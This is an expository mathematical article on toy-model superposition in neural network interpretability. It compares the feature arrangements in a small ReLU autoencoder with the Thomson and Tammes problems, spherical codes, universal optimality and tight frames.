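# The Thomson problem and spherical codes as models of how neural networks place features in superposition

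## The toy autoencoder and three problems about points on a sphere

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. The layer computes a list of m numbers from its input, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that those numbers encode, such as a curve or a dog's snout in an image. If every feature has its own direction and all the directions meet at right angles, there is room for m features. With more than m, some directions must overlap, and an active feature then produces a faint false reading of others. This matters to interpretability researchers, who try to find out what the numbers inside a network represent, because overlap is one proposed reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

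In small networks, at least, features overlap in regular patterns. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found feature directions that formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and symmetrical solids. Several of these figures were already known as the lowest-energy arrangements of electric charges on a sphere, a problem that dates from 1904. Elhage and colleagues argued that the resemblance arises because part of the quantity that training minimises has the form of an energy between points on a sphere, and they called this part "vaguely similar to the famous Thomson problem in chemistry".

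### The network

Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature x_i is 0 with probability S, independently of the rest, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, and the density p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. With 20 features and p = 0.05, an input has one active feature on average, and more than a third of inputs have none.

The network is an autoencoder, which means that its training target is its own input. The difficulty is that the input has to pass through a hidden layer of only m dimensions, fewer than n. The first step is

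h = Wx

where W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Column i of W is w_i, the direction of feature i, and an active feature adds x_i w_i to h. The second step uses the same matrix to go back:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of n constants called biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Training changes W and b in small steps to lower the loss, which is the average over inputs of the squared error Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)². Elhage and colleagues also ran versions that weighted some features more heavily in this sum, but the comparison with spheres starts from equal weights.

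Before the bias and ReLU, output i is Σ_j (w_i·w_j) x_j. If all the directions have length 1, the term with j = i is exactly x_i. Every other term is interference, a false signal in output i from another active feature j. Its size depends on the inner product t = w_i·w_j, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

The smallest case shows what the ReLU contributes. With two features, one hidden dimension, W = [1, −1] and no bias, the two feature directions are opposite. For the input (0.8, 0), the hidden value is 0.8 and the product WᵀWx is (0.8, −0.8). A linear network would output this product, with a squared error of 0.64. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the output is (0.8, 0), which matches the input. Reconstruction fails only when both features are active. For the input (0.8, 0.5), the hidden value is 0.3, the output is (0.3, 0), and the squared error is 0.5.

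The loss from that failure depends on the density. Averaged over all inputs, the opposite pair has a loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both features are active. If the network always output 0 for the second feature instead, the loss would be p/3. At p = 0.05 these losses are 0.0008 and 0.0167, so superposition reduces the loss by a factor of twenty. At p = 1 the pair has a loss of 1/3, which is worse than the 1/12 for a network that stores one feature and always outputs the mean value 1/2 for the other.

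Besides producing that constant output of 1/2, a bias can suppress small positive interference. Suppose two directions of length 1 have t = 0.3 and the input is (1, 0). Without a bias, the output is (1, 0.3) and the squared error is 0.09. A bias of −0.15 on both outputs gives (0.85, 0.15), with an error of 0.045. So a negative bias removes some of the false signal, but also some of the true one. If t were −0.3, the ReLU would remove the interference without a bias, leaving the true signal intact. This asymmetry between positive and negative t has no counterpart among electric charges, which is the first reason to be careful with the analogy.

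### Charges, pollen and codes

J. J. Thomson posed his problem while working on a model of the atom in which electrons sit inside a ball of positive charge. Physicists abandoned that model long ago, but the geometrical problem remains. The modern Thomson problem is to place N equal charges on a sphere of radius 1 to minimize the total Coulomb energy, which is the sum of 1/r over all pairs, where r is the straight-line distance between two charges. *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem* (Amore, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem's early history through Föppl, who studied the stability of arrangements of up to 14 charges, and describes the general problem as still open.

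Nothing in the geometry requires the repulsion to be exactly 1/r. The Riesz energies replace it with a power:

E_s = Σ 1/r^s, summed over all pairs

The Thomson problem is the case s = 1, and by convention s = 0 stands for the logarithmic energy, the sum of −log r. The exponent controls how far the repulsion reaches. At s = 1, doubling the distance between two points halves their energy. At s = 15, it divides their energy by 32,768, so only near neighbours add much to the total.

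In 1930 the Dutch botanist Pieter Tammes, who was studying the pores on pollen grains, arrived at a problem with no energy in it at all. The Tammes problem is to place N points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. It is nonetheless the limit of the Riesz problems for large s, and the argument is short. Let δ be the smallest distance in some arrangement. The closest pair contributes 1/δ^s to the energy, and none of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs contributes more, so

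1/δ^s ≤ E_s ≤ N(N − 1)/2 × 1/δ^s

A Tammes solution has a smallest distance Δ that is greater than this arrangement's δ. This arrangement's energy is at least 1/δ^s, and the Tammes solution's energy is at most N(N − 1)/2 × 1/Δ^s. The Tammes solution therefore has the lower energy once (Δ/δ)^s exceeds N(N − 1)/2, which happens for large enough s however close δ is to Δ.

A spherical code is a set of N unit vectors in m dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all at most some bound t. This is equivalent to requiring a minimum distance r between the vectors, where r² = 2 − 2t, so the Tammes problem amounts to finding the code with the lowest bound for a given N and m. One can also fix the bound and look for the largest possible N. In the autoencoder, the inner product of two feature vectors is their interference, so t limits the worst false signal between any two features. Both codes and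 energies are defined in any number of dimensions, so they can be applied to hidden layers, which rarely have three.

### What the best arrangements are

Mathematicians have worked hardest on individual cases in three dimensions. The angles in the table are between nearest neighbours, measured at the centre of the sphere. All the Tammes solutions listed have proofs.

| N | Thomson solution | Angle | Tammes solution | Angle | Status of the Thomson solution |
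|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | antipodal pair | 180° | same | 180° | proved |
| 3 | equilateral triangle on a great circle | 120° | same | 120° | proved |
| 4 | regular tetrahedron | 109.5° | same | 109.5° | proved |
| 5 | triangular bipyramid | 90° | **differs**: a whole family, the bipyramid among them | 90° | proved by computer, 2010 |
| 6 | regular octahedron | 90° | same | 90° | proved |
| 7 | pentagonal bipyramid | 72° | **differs**: one pole and two staggered triangles | 77.9° | proofs claimed in 2026 |
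| 8 | square antiprism | 71.7° | a flatter square antiprism | 74.9° | computer-assisted proof, 2026 |
| 12 | regular icosahedron | 63.4° | same | 63.4° | proved |

The results in the rows for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points are easy to carry over to another setting because the same arrangements are optimal under many different laws of repulsion. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) notes in its survey of known cases that a theorem of Cohn and Kumar makes these arrangements optimal for the logarithmic energy and for every positive s. The theorem covers every completely monotonic function of the squared distance, a class of smooth, decreasing repulsions whose successive derivatives alternate in sign. An arrangement that is optimal for all of these functions is called universally optimal.

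Five points are the first case without a universal optimum, according to *Order and disorder in energy minimization* (2010). The Coulomb solution is the triangular bipyramid, which has two points at the poles and three evenly spaced around the equator. No one had proved it optimal until Richard Schwartz did so with computer assistance in *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem* (2010). The bipyramid also solves the Tammes problem, but it is not the only solution. The three equatorial points can move along the equator, and as long as they stay at least 90° apart, the smallest distance between any two points is still √2.

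A steep Riesz energy breaks this tie in favour of a pyramid with a square base. *Divide and Conquer* (Schwartz, 2023) proves that the bipyramid has the lowest energy up to a value of s between 15.046 and 15.049, and that a square pyramid has the lowest energy just above that value. The pyramid has lower energy at large s because it has fewer close pairs. The bipyramid has six pairs at distance √2. In a square pyramid whose base lies slightly below the equator, the top point is a little further than √2 from the four base points, so at large s only the four sides of the base add much energy.

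For seven points the two problems have different answers. The Thomson arrangement is a pentagonal bipyramid, with a ring of five around the equator whose neighbours are 72° apart. The Tammes arrangement has one point at a pole, three below it, and three more in the gaps below those, which raises the smallest angle to 77.9°. By the inequality for the limit, with 21 pairs, the bipyramid must stop minimizing the energy by s = 46 at the latest.

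For a long time, the evidence for the Thomson answer at N = 7 was numerical. Rathbun and Ridgway (2020), in *Some spherical codes in S2 and their algebraic numbers*, catalogued the lowest-energy arrangements that computer searches could find for 1 to 65 points under the logarithmic, 1/r and 1/r² potentials. Their searches agreed with each other to dozens of digits, which is persuasive but not proof, and their final check on the second derivatives of the energy can only certify a local minimum. Claims of proof came in 2026. Hung Tran of Vals AI announced a proof in September that the proof checker Lean accepts. Shen (2026), in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*, claims that the pentagonal bipyramid is the exact and unique minimum. An earlier certificate by Kuznetsov and Sahinidis held only to within numerical tolerance.

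For eight points, the Thomson and Tammes solutions are both square antiprisms (two parallel squares, one turned by 45° against the other), but their heights differ. On a sphere of radius 1, each square lies 0.560 from the centre in the Thomson solution and 0.511 in the Tammes solution. Kryvonos and colleagues proved that an antiprism is the unique minimum for the logarithmic and Coulomb energies, with a slightly different height for each, and checked the whole proof in Lean. They credit the main ideas to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They also found completely monotonic repulsions for which no square antiprism of any height is best, which refutes a conjecture of Cohn and Woo. So even for eight points, the best arrangement under one energy may not be the best under another.

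An optimizer can also miss the best arrangement, even when that arrangement is known. Amore and colleagues searched for local minima of the Coulomb energy, arrangements that no small movement of the charges can improve, for up to 150 charges, and found that the number of minima grows exponentially with N. Gradient descent on a network's loss can get stuck in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues reported that with two hidden dimensions they had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

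### How much of a dimension a feature occupies

Comparing trained networks with these solids requires a measurement that works when m is 30 and nobody can draw the result. Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how much of every feature, itself included, lies along the same line. A feature at right angles to all others has D_i = 1, and a feature that the network does not represent has D_i = 0.

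In an antipodal pair, the two inner products are 1 and −1, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, the other two directions are 120° away, with inner products of −1/2, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values of D_i add up to the number of dimensions in use, which is 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the pair and 3 × 2/3 = 2 for the triangle. Elhage and colleagues observed the same in trained networks whenever the features were "packed efficiently". For a regular polygon or Platonic solid with N corners in m dimensions, D_i is always m/N.

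This makes D_i good for detecting regular structure but poor for identifying which structure it is. The formula squares the inner products, which removes their sign, so two features that share exactly the same direction also score 1/2, even though the network cannot tell them apart. Different solids can also have nearly the same score. The corners of a cube give 0.375 and those of the Thomson antiprism give 0.374, so a cluster of features near 3/8 could be either, and distinguishing them requires the individual inner products.

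The "generalized Thomson problem" of Elhage and colleagues assumes that a fixed number of features have directions of length 1, the rest have length 0, all features count equally, and the biases are zero. A sphere problem takes such conditions as given, but in training most of them result from gradient descent, which determines how many features the network represents, how long their directions are and what the biases become, as well as where the directions point. The energy also comes from the data and the ReLU rather than from Coulomb's law, and the cases of five, seven and eight points show that a different energy can change the solution. Does solving a sphere problem, then, tell us where a trained network puts its features?

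## How the reconstruction loss becomes an energy between points

The loss is an average over all inputs, and inputs differ in how many features are active. Features switch on independently, so a particular set of k features is active, with the other n − k at zero, with probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Elhage and colleagues use this to split the loss into one term for each number of active features:

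L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n

L_k is the expected squared error, summed over every possible set of k active features. The energy comes from L_1, the term for inputs with exactly one active feature.

### Why inputs with one active feature matter most

When no feature is active, output i is ReLU(b_i), so L_0 = Σ_i ReLU(b_i)². This term is zero unless some bias is positive. For sparse data it has by far the largest weight, so it mainly keeps biases from rising much above zero.

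If no bias is positive, L_1 is the first term that contributes, and every later term has at least one more factor of p. So for a given network, L/p approaches L_1 as p goes to 0. How small p must be depends on the number of features, n. Inputs with exactly two active features are (n − 1)p/(2(1 − p)) times as common as inputs with exactly one. With 20 features and p = 0.05, that ratio is one half. In that case, 38% of inputs have one active feature and 26% have more than one. At p = 0.01, 16.5% have one and 1.7% have more than one. So np has to be small, which is a much stronger condition than a small p when n is in the hundreds.

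L_1 may matter more than these percentages suggest. Elhage and colleagues found that trained features often fall into small groups whose directions are at right angles to those of every other group. Active features in different groups do not interfere with each other, so only the number active within each group matters. In a group of five at p = 0.05, exactly one feature is active in 20.4% of inputs and exactly two in 2.1%.

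None of this helps to compare arrangements that all have L_1 = 0, such as the antipodal pair. The rare inputs with two active features determine which of these arrangements is best.

### The energy of a pair

Suppose that only feature i is active, with value x. Output i is ReLU(|w_i|²x + b_i) and ought to be x. Every other output j is ReLU(tx + b_j), with t = w_i·w_j, and ought to be 0. Since x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1,

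L_1 = Σ_i ∫ (x − ReLU(|w_i|²x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ ReLU(tx + b_j)² dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Now give every direction length 1 and every bias the value 0. Output i is then exactly x, so only the interference remains. ReLU(tx) is x·max(0, t), and the average of x² is 1/3, so

L_1 = (1/3) Σ_{i≠j} max(0, t)²

A feature with a direction of length 0 always produces the output 0, which costs ∫x² dx = 1/3. It is convenient to multiply everything by 3, so that leaving out one feature costs 1. In these units, a network that represents N of its n features has a one-active loss of

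Σ_{i≠j} max(0, t)² + (n − N)

The sum runs over ordered pairs, because feature i disturbs output j and feature j disturbs output i. Two directions with positive t therefore cost 2t² between them. To compare this with charges, use the relation t = 1 − r²/2 between inner product and distance:

max(0, t)² = (1 − r²/2)² if r < √2, and 0 if r ≥ √2

This is the energy in the "generalized Thomson problem" of Elhage and colleagues, and the derivation uses each of their assumptions. Unit lengths put the points on a sphere. Zero biases make the interference depend on t alone, and fixing the number of represented features makes n − N constant. Equal importance weights all pairs equally. If feature i had weight I_i in the loss, features i and j would together contribute (I_i + I_j)t², whereas the energy of two unequal charges is proportional to the product of the charges.

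Elhage and colleagues derive the formula using only inputs with x = 1. Without biases, this changes the result only by the factor of 1/3, since every error is proportional to x². They describe the result as packing points on a sphere with "a slightly unusual energy function", but later in the same work they say there is "a very real sense" in which the network solves a version of the Thomson problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the same sum and calls it "reminiscent of the Thomson problem".

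### How it differs from the energy of charges

Like Coulomb energy, the one-active loss depends only on the relative positions of the directions, so rotating them all together does not change the loss. The table compares the two energies for a single pair.

| Angle between the directions | Coulomb energy, 1/r | One-active loss of the pair, 2·max(0, t)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | infinite | 2 |
| 30° | 1.93 | 1.50 |
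| 45° | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 72° | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.58 | 0 |
| 180° | 0.50 | 0 |

Features stop interacting once the angle between them reaches 90°, whereas charges repel at every distance. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore uses the term "harmful interference" only for positive inner products, which correspond to angles below 90°. Many arrangements can share the minimum energy, because the energy is zero whenever every angle is at least 90°. Moving the directions within that limit would almost always change the Coulomb energy, however, which is why charges usually settle into one definite shape.

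Two charges can never occupy the same place, but two coincident features add only 2 to the loss. The repulsion between features also fades as they get close. At an angle θ their energy is 2cos²θ, which falls at a rate of 2 sin 2θ as the directions separate. This rate peaks at 45° and is zero at both 0° and 90°, so no force pushes apart two directions that coincide exactly, although the slightest disturbance will separate them. *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* (Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues, 2008) reports a related difficulty in computer searches. Energies that stay finite at zero distance push nearby points apart with only a bounded force, and the calculations often converge more slowly than they do for inverse powers.

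A network can leave features out, whereas the number of charges in the Thomson problem is fixed. Omitting a feature adds 1 to the loss, so two directions less than 45° apart add more than dropping one of them would. For example, twelve charges in three dimensions form an icosahedron, in which each point has five neighbours with t = 1/√5. With unit lengths and zero biases, twelve features in that shape have a loss of 12 × 5 × 1/5 = 12. The network could instead place six features in an octahedron, where they do not interfere, and leave out the other six for a loss of 6. The number of points is therefore part of the solution. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the lowest loss for some data and hidden widths leaves some directions with zero or near-zero length, and the paper computes an effective number of represented features from the lengths.

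Intermediate lengths can also reduce the loss. If two directions are fixed 60° apart and both have squared length a, each output reproduces its own feature as ax instead of x, and the pair's loss is 2(1 − a)² + 2(a/2)². The minimum is 0.40, at a = 0.8, compared with 0.50 at a = 1.

Adjusting the biases changes the loss more and reverses the direction in which the lengths should change. When both the lengths and biases can vary, the lowest loss for the same pair is about 0.23, at a squared length near 1.5 and biases near −0.42. The Thomson problem has no counterpart to either adjustment, so Elhage and colleagues' phrase "vaguely similar" seems more accurate than their phrase "a very real sense".

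### The exact one-active loss

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the integrals in L_1 without fixing the lengths or the biases. Every input in their data has exactly one active feature, chosen uniformly, which is the limit of very sparse data. They write the loss as H/(3n), where H is the one-active loss in the units used here, and call H the potential of the toy model.

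H is a sum over outputs. For output i, let a be the squared length |w_i|², b the bias b_i, and t the inner product of w_i with another direction w_j.

| Bias | When feature i itself is active | When another feature j is active |
|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 0 | (1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a + b³/a², as long as a > 0 and b ≥ −a; otherwise 1 | (t + b)³/t if t > −b; otherwise 0 |
| b > 0 | (1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² | −b³/t if t < −b; otherwise t² + 3tb + 3b² |

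When the bias is negative, the output stays at 0 until x reaches −b/a. Above that threshold the error is (1 − a)x − b, because the output has the wrong slope unless a = 1 and is also too low by a constant amount. The term (1 − a)² is the loss from the slope error, and 3b² is the loss from the constant error. The term −3(1 − a)b comes from the product of the two errors. It is negative when a is above 1, because a steeper slope partly offsets the negative bias. The two cubic terms correct for inputs below the threshold, where the ReLU stops the output from going negative and so makes the error smaller than the other terms imply. If the bias is below −a, the output is 0 for every x and the loss is 1, as for an omitted feature.

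The interference term also has a threshold, since feature j affects output i only when its value exceeds −b/t. At b = 0 the term equals t², the pair energy from before. It reaches zero at b = −t, so a sufficiently negative bias removes all positive interference.

A positive bias is expensive because output i is then wrong whenever some other feature is active, even one at right angles to it. It pays mainly for omitted features. With a = 0 and all the inner products zero, the contributions to output i add up to

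1 − 3b + 3b² + 3(n − 1)b² = 1 − 3b + 3nb²

This is lowest at b = 1/(2n), the value Chen and colleagues find for omitted features. The penalty for omitting a feature is then 1 − 3/(4n), or 0.875 for six features. In the data of Elhage and colleagues, where features are active independently, the best bias for an omitted feature is its mean value p/2, and the penalty is 1 − 3p/4. In both cases the penalty is close to 1 when features are rare.

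The same formula shows that the assumptions of unit lengths and zero biases behind the generalized Thomson problem can hold at a minimum only where the pair energy is zero. Under those assumptions, lowering b_i by a small amount ε reduces the interference in output i by about 3ε times the sum of its positive inner products, while the damage to its own signal is only about 3ε². If any of those inner products is positive, the reduction exceeds the damage for small enough ε, so the network can lower its one-active loss by making a bias negative. When the pair energy is positive, gradient descent therefore tends to move the network away from the conditions under which that energy was derived.

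Trained networks behave this way. Elhage and colleagues report that their pentagons do not lie on the unit circle. They attribute this to slightly negative biases, with the lengths adjusting to compensate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) analyses a similar loss with one active feature per input. It does not find the optimal W and b, but argues that the squared lengths should be close to 1 and the biases should be small and negative, about the same size as the inner products.

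Setting x = 1 instead of averaging over x can overstate how much a bias helps. For two unit directions with t = 0.3, biases of −0.15 halve the squared error when the active feature has the value 1, but averaged over all values they reduce the pair's loss only from 0.18 to 0.144. The benefit is smaller because a bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals, even though weak signals cause little interference. At unit length, the best bias for this pair is about −0.085, which reduces the loss to 0.107.

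The biases further complicate treating the loss as an energy. Each output has a single bias to handle the interference from all the other features, so the best value of that bias depends on every neighbour at once. If the network always used the best biases for a given set of directions, the energy would no longer be a sum over pairs, and adding a third direction could change the energy between the first two.

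Adjusting the lengths and biases can change which arrangement has the lower loss. With unit lengths and zero biases, the icosahedron has a loss of 12, twice that of an octahedron that represents six features and omits the other six. When all twelve directions have a squared length of 2.21 and a bias of −0.99, the icosahedron's loss falls to about 2.07. Omitting six features still gives a loss of about 5.6, even with the best positive biases.

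### Universal optimality and the ReLU energy

*Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres* (Cohn and Kumar, 2006) proves that universally optimal arrangements, such as the tetrahedron and the octahedron, minimize every energy that is a completely monotonic function of the squared distance s = r², with derivatives that alternate in sign. The theorem therefore guarantees that these arrangements are optimal here only if the loss gives an energy of this kind. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (Cohn, 2016) explains the conditions on the first two derivatives physically. A decreasing energy makes the force repulsive, and convexity makes it stronger at short distances.

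Two families of arrangements satisfy the theorem in every dimension. A regular simplex has at most m + 1 points in m dimensions, all at the same distance from each other, like an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. A cross-polytope has 2m points, one at each end of every axis, like an octahedron. Its points correspond to m antipodal pairs of features, with the pairs at right angles to each other.

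By Cohn and Kumar's criterion, an arrangement is universally optimal if its points are spread evenly enough for the number of different distances between them. If there are k distances, the average of any polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 over the points must equal its average over the whole sphere. A simplex has one distance, so the only requirement is that its centre of mass is at the centre of the sphere. A cross-polytope has two distances, √2 and 2, so the averages must agree up to degree 3, which they do.

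A tangent line to the energy function is enough to prove that no arrangement of N points has lower energy than a simplex. In a simplex, every pair has the squared distance s₀ = 2 + 2/(N − 1). Because the energy function is convex, it never goes below its tangent line at s₀, so the energy of any arrangement is at least the total given by the line. The line slopes downwards, so this total is lowest when the sum of the squared distances is largest. Over ordered pairs, that sum is 2N² − 2|Σx|², where Σx is the vector sum of the points, so it is at most 2N². A simplex reaches 2N² because its points balance around the centre, and its energy equals the line's total because all its pairs are at s₀, where the line touches the function.

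When the arrangement has more than one distance between points, a straight line is not enough, so Cohn and Kumar use a polynomial that touches the energy function at each of those distances. They use the signs of the function's higher derivatives to show that the polynomial stays below it.

The ReLU energy does not satisfy the hypothesis because it is not completely monotonic. As a function of s, it is (1 − s/2)² up to s = 2, where the two directions are at right angles, and zero from there to s = 4. Completely monotonic functions are analytic (near every point, they equal their own power series), and an analytic function that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere. The ReLU energy is positive below s = 2, so it is not analytic, and its second derivative jumps from 1/2 to 0 at s = 2.

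That distance also occurs in a cross-polytope. In two dimensions the cross-polytope is a square, and Chen and colleagues note that their potential is not analytic there.

Simplices and cross-polytopes still minimise the ReLU energy, even though it does not satisfy the hypothesis of Cohn and Kumar's theorem. For simplices, the proof needs only a decreasing, convex function, and the ReLU energy is both, at least if "decreasing" allows flat stretches. But the result is trivial, because neither arrangement has positive inner products, so both have zero energy, the lowest possible. For inverse powers, Cohn and Kumar also show that no other arrangement does as well, apart from rotations and reflections. This uniqueness is lost with the ReLU energy, which is also zero for any other arrangement without positive inner products.

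The conclusion can fail outside these families. Cohn and Kumar say their method needs only derivatives up to order 2k, or one fewer when the arrangement contains the antipode of every point. The icosahedron has three distances, so it needs five derivatives with the right signs, but the ReLU energy lacks even a continuous second derivative. Cohn and Kumar also show that a decreasing, convex energy is not always enough. For the function s³ − 48s + 128, the icosahedron is a saddle point, and the lowest energy for twelve points comes from placing three at each corner of a tetrahedron.

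The icosahedron also does not minimise the ReLU energy with unit lengths and zero biases. Its vertices form two poles and two rings of five points, with each point of the upper ring above a gap in the lower one. Turning the upper ring by 36° puts its points directly above those of the lower ring. Before the turn, ten pairs between the rings have t = 0.447. Afterwards, five have t = 0.6 and ten have t = 0.047. The other positive inner products stay the same, and the total energy falls from 12 to 11.64. Even a very small turn lowers the energy, so the icosahedron is not a local minimum. For charges, the same turn raises the energy because the icosahedron is universally optimal.

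Universally optimal arrangements are rare. Cohn and Kumar proved that none exists in m dimensions with more than m + 1 but fewer than 2m points. Ballinger and colleagues searched for new ones with up to 64 points and found only two candidates, 40 points in ten dimensions and 64 in fourteen. For a hidden layer of 30 dimensions, the only known cases listed in Cohn's lectures are simplices, with at most 31 points, and the cross-polytope, with 60. All of these have zero ReLU energy. A layer of this size that represents more than 60 features must have some positive interference, and the theorem gives no prediction for that case.

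## Linear and quadratic decoders, where the sign of interference does not matter

Suppose the second step of the autoencoder keeps its bias but loses its ReLU, so that x′ = WᵀWx + b. The best bias corrects the average of every output, which leaves only the variation around that average to reconstruct. Since the features are independent and have the same variance σ², the loss is

L = σ² [Σ_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} t²]

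Dividing by σ² gives units in which an omitted feature again costs 1. If N features have directions of length 1 and the rest have length 0, the loss in these units is

Σ_{i≠j} t² + (n − N)

This loss is the ReLU network's one-active loss with t² in place of max(0, t)². When the target is 0, linear outputs of −0.8 and +0.8 have the same squared error, so two opposite directions now add 2 to the loss, the same as two identical ones.

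The linear formula is also exact at every density, because p affects only σ². This fits a remark by Elhage and colleagues that the solution of a well-optimised linear model does not depend on sparsity.

### The frame potential

If the sum of t² also includes each direction's product with itself, it becomes the frame potential, which Benedetto and Fickus (2003), in *Finite normalized tight frames*, introduced for a different purpose:

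FP = Σ_{i,j} (w_i·w_j)²

A frame is a set of vectors that spans the space. It is tight if there is a constant A such that Σ_i (w_i·x)² = A|x|² for every vector x, which means roughly that the vectors cover every axis equally. The corners of any Platonic solid form a tight frame. Benedetto and Fickus proved that for N unit vectors in m dimensions, with N ≥ m, the minimum frame potential is N²/m, and only tight frames reach it.

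The value N²/m comes from the m × m matrix WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure how much of the total squared length lies along each of m perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues add up to N, because every unit vector contributes 1, and their squares add up to the frame potential. Since the eigenvalues have a fixed sum, the frame potential is smallest when they are all equal. Each eigenvalue is then N/m, which is the condition for a tight frame, and the frame potential is m × (N/m)² = N²/m.

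Every local minimum is also a global minimum. This is a less obvious part of the theorem, and *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) gives a simplified proof of it. Gradient descent can therefore reliably produce tight frames, as *Fusion Frame Homotopy and Tightening Fusion Frames by Gradient Descent* (2022) points out. Coulomb energy is much less convenient to minimize because it has many local minima.

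The frame potential also corresponds to a force between points, which Benedetto and Kebo compare with the Coulomb force in *Finite frames and quantum detection*. For points a and b at distance r, the Coulomb force is (a − b)/r³, while the "frame force" is (a·b)(a − b), or (1 − r²/2)(a − b). The factor 1 − r²/2 changes sign at r = √2, where the points are 90° apart. Points closer than this repel each other and points farther apart attract, so a pair tends towards a right angle, whereas two charges would move to opposite ends of the sphere.

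Reversing a direction leaves every t² unchanged. The frame potential therefore depends on lines through the centre rather than on points on the sphere, so very different arrangements can have the same value. The table gives the interference for some arrangements of unit directions, summed over ordered pairs and excluding self-terms.

| Directions | Linear: Σ t² | ReLU: Σ max(0, t)² |
|---|---|---|
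| Four in a plane, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | 4 | 0 |
| Four in a plane, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 4 | 3 |
| Four in a plane, two at 0° and two at 90° | 4 | 4 |
| Five in three dimensions, triangular bipyramid | 3.50 | 0 |
| Five in three dimensions, evenly spaced on a cone | 3.33 | 2.91 |

All three arrangements in the plane are tight frames, even the one with coincident directions. In three dimensions, the better arrangement depends on which of the two energies is used. The bipyramid solves the Thomson problem for five charges, but it is not tight, because its two poles contribute more squared length along the vertical axis than the other three points contribute along either horizontal axis. The cone is tight if each of its five directions lies 54.7° from the cone's axis, even though they all point into the same half of the sphere.

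Some pairs can overlap badly even when the sum of squares is low. Elhage and colleagues contrast the sum with coherence, the largest |t| of any pair, a standard quantity in compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements). Minimising coherence is the Tammes problem for lines instead of points. Chen, Hardin and Saff (2020), in *On the Search for Tight Frames of Low Coherence*, mention a generalised frame potential that replaces t² with a power |t|^q. As q grows, the worst pair dominates the sum, so minimising the potential approaches minimising coherence, much as minimising Riesz energy moves from the Thomson problem towards the Tammes problem as its exponent grows.

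### Why a linear network gains nothing from superposition

With unit lengths, the theorem gives the lowest possible loss for any N ≥ m:

N²/m − N + (n − N) = (n − m) + (N − m)²/m

The last term is the penalty for storing more than m features. At N = 2m it equals m, and the total loss is n, which is no better than storing nothing.

Shorter directions can remove this penalty, but they cannot make the loss lower than it would be without superposition. In units of σ², the loss is the sum of the squared entries of I − WᵀW, which equals Σ(1 − μ)² over the n eigenvalues μ of WᵀW. Because the hidden layer has m dimensions, at least n − m eigenvalues are zero, and each zero adds 1 to the loss. The loss is therefore at least n − m, and m perpendicular directions of length 1 already achieve that.

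This is the usual argument from principal component analysis, which finds the m directions along which data vary most. No linear autoencoder can retain more variance than those m directions capture.

Elhage and colleagues also give an explanation based on work by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn. They adapt it to the model x′ = WᵀWx with Gaussian inputs and obtain a loss with two competing parts, a "feature benefit" from representing more features and a cost from interference. For a proof that superposition is never optimal, they suggest solving for a zero gradient. With equal importance, the gradient is zero when W = WWᵀW, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives a condition on every feature:

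|w_i|²(1 − |w_i|²) = Σ_{j≠i} t²

If w_i has length 1, the left side is zero, so no other direction can overlap with it. A feature that shares its dimension must have a direction shorter than 1, so the network reproduces it too weakly.

Elhage and colleagues are right that representing more than m features is "never worthwhile", but when features are equally important, it can give the same loss as representing only m. With two features and one hidden dimension, for example, W = [1, 0] reproduces the first feature perfectly and omits the second, for a loss of 1. W = [0.71, −0.71] reproduces both at half strength, with interference, and its loss is also 1. The antipodal pair W = [1, −1], which works well with a ReLU, has a loss of 2.

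*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in terms of variance. When one dimension stores both features, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU decoder, the unexplained fraction goes to zero as the features become sparser.

When features differ in importance, a linear model does best by representing the most important ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model on 20 features with five hidden dimensions, where each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. The model learned the five most important features, as principal component analysis would.

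### A quadratic network that does use superposition

It would be natural to conclude that superposition requires a decoder that treats positive and negative interference differently. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a counterexample. Their network has to compute a single number,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network calculates h = Wx, squares each of the m hidden values and adds them up, together with a bias. Its output is |Wx|² + b, so it has only m squares with which to imitate a sum of n.

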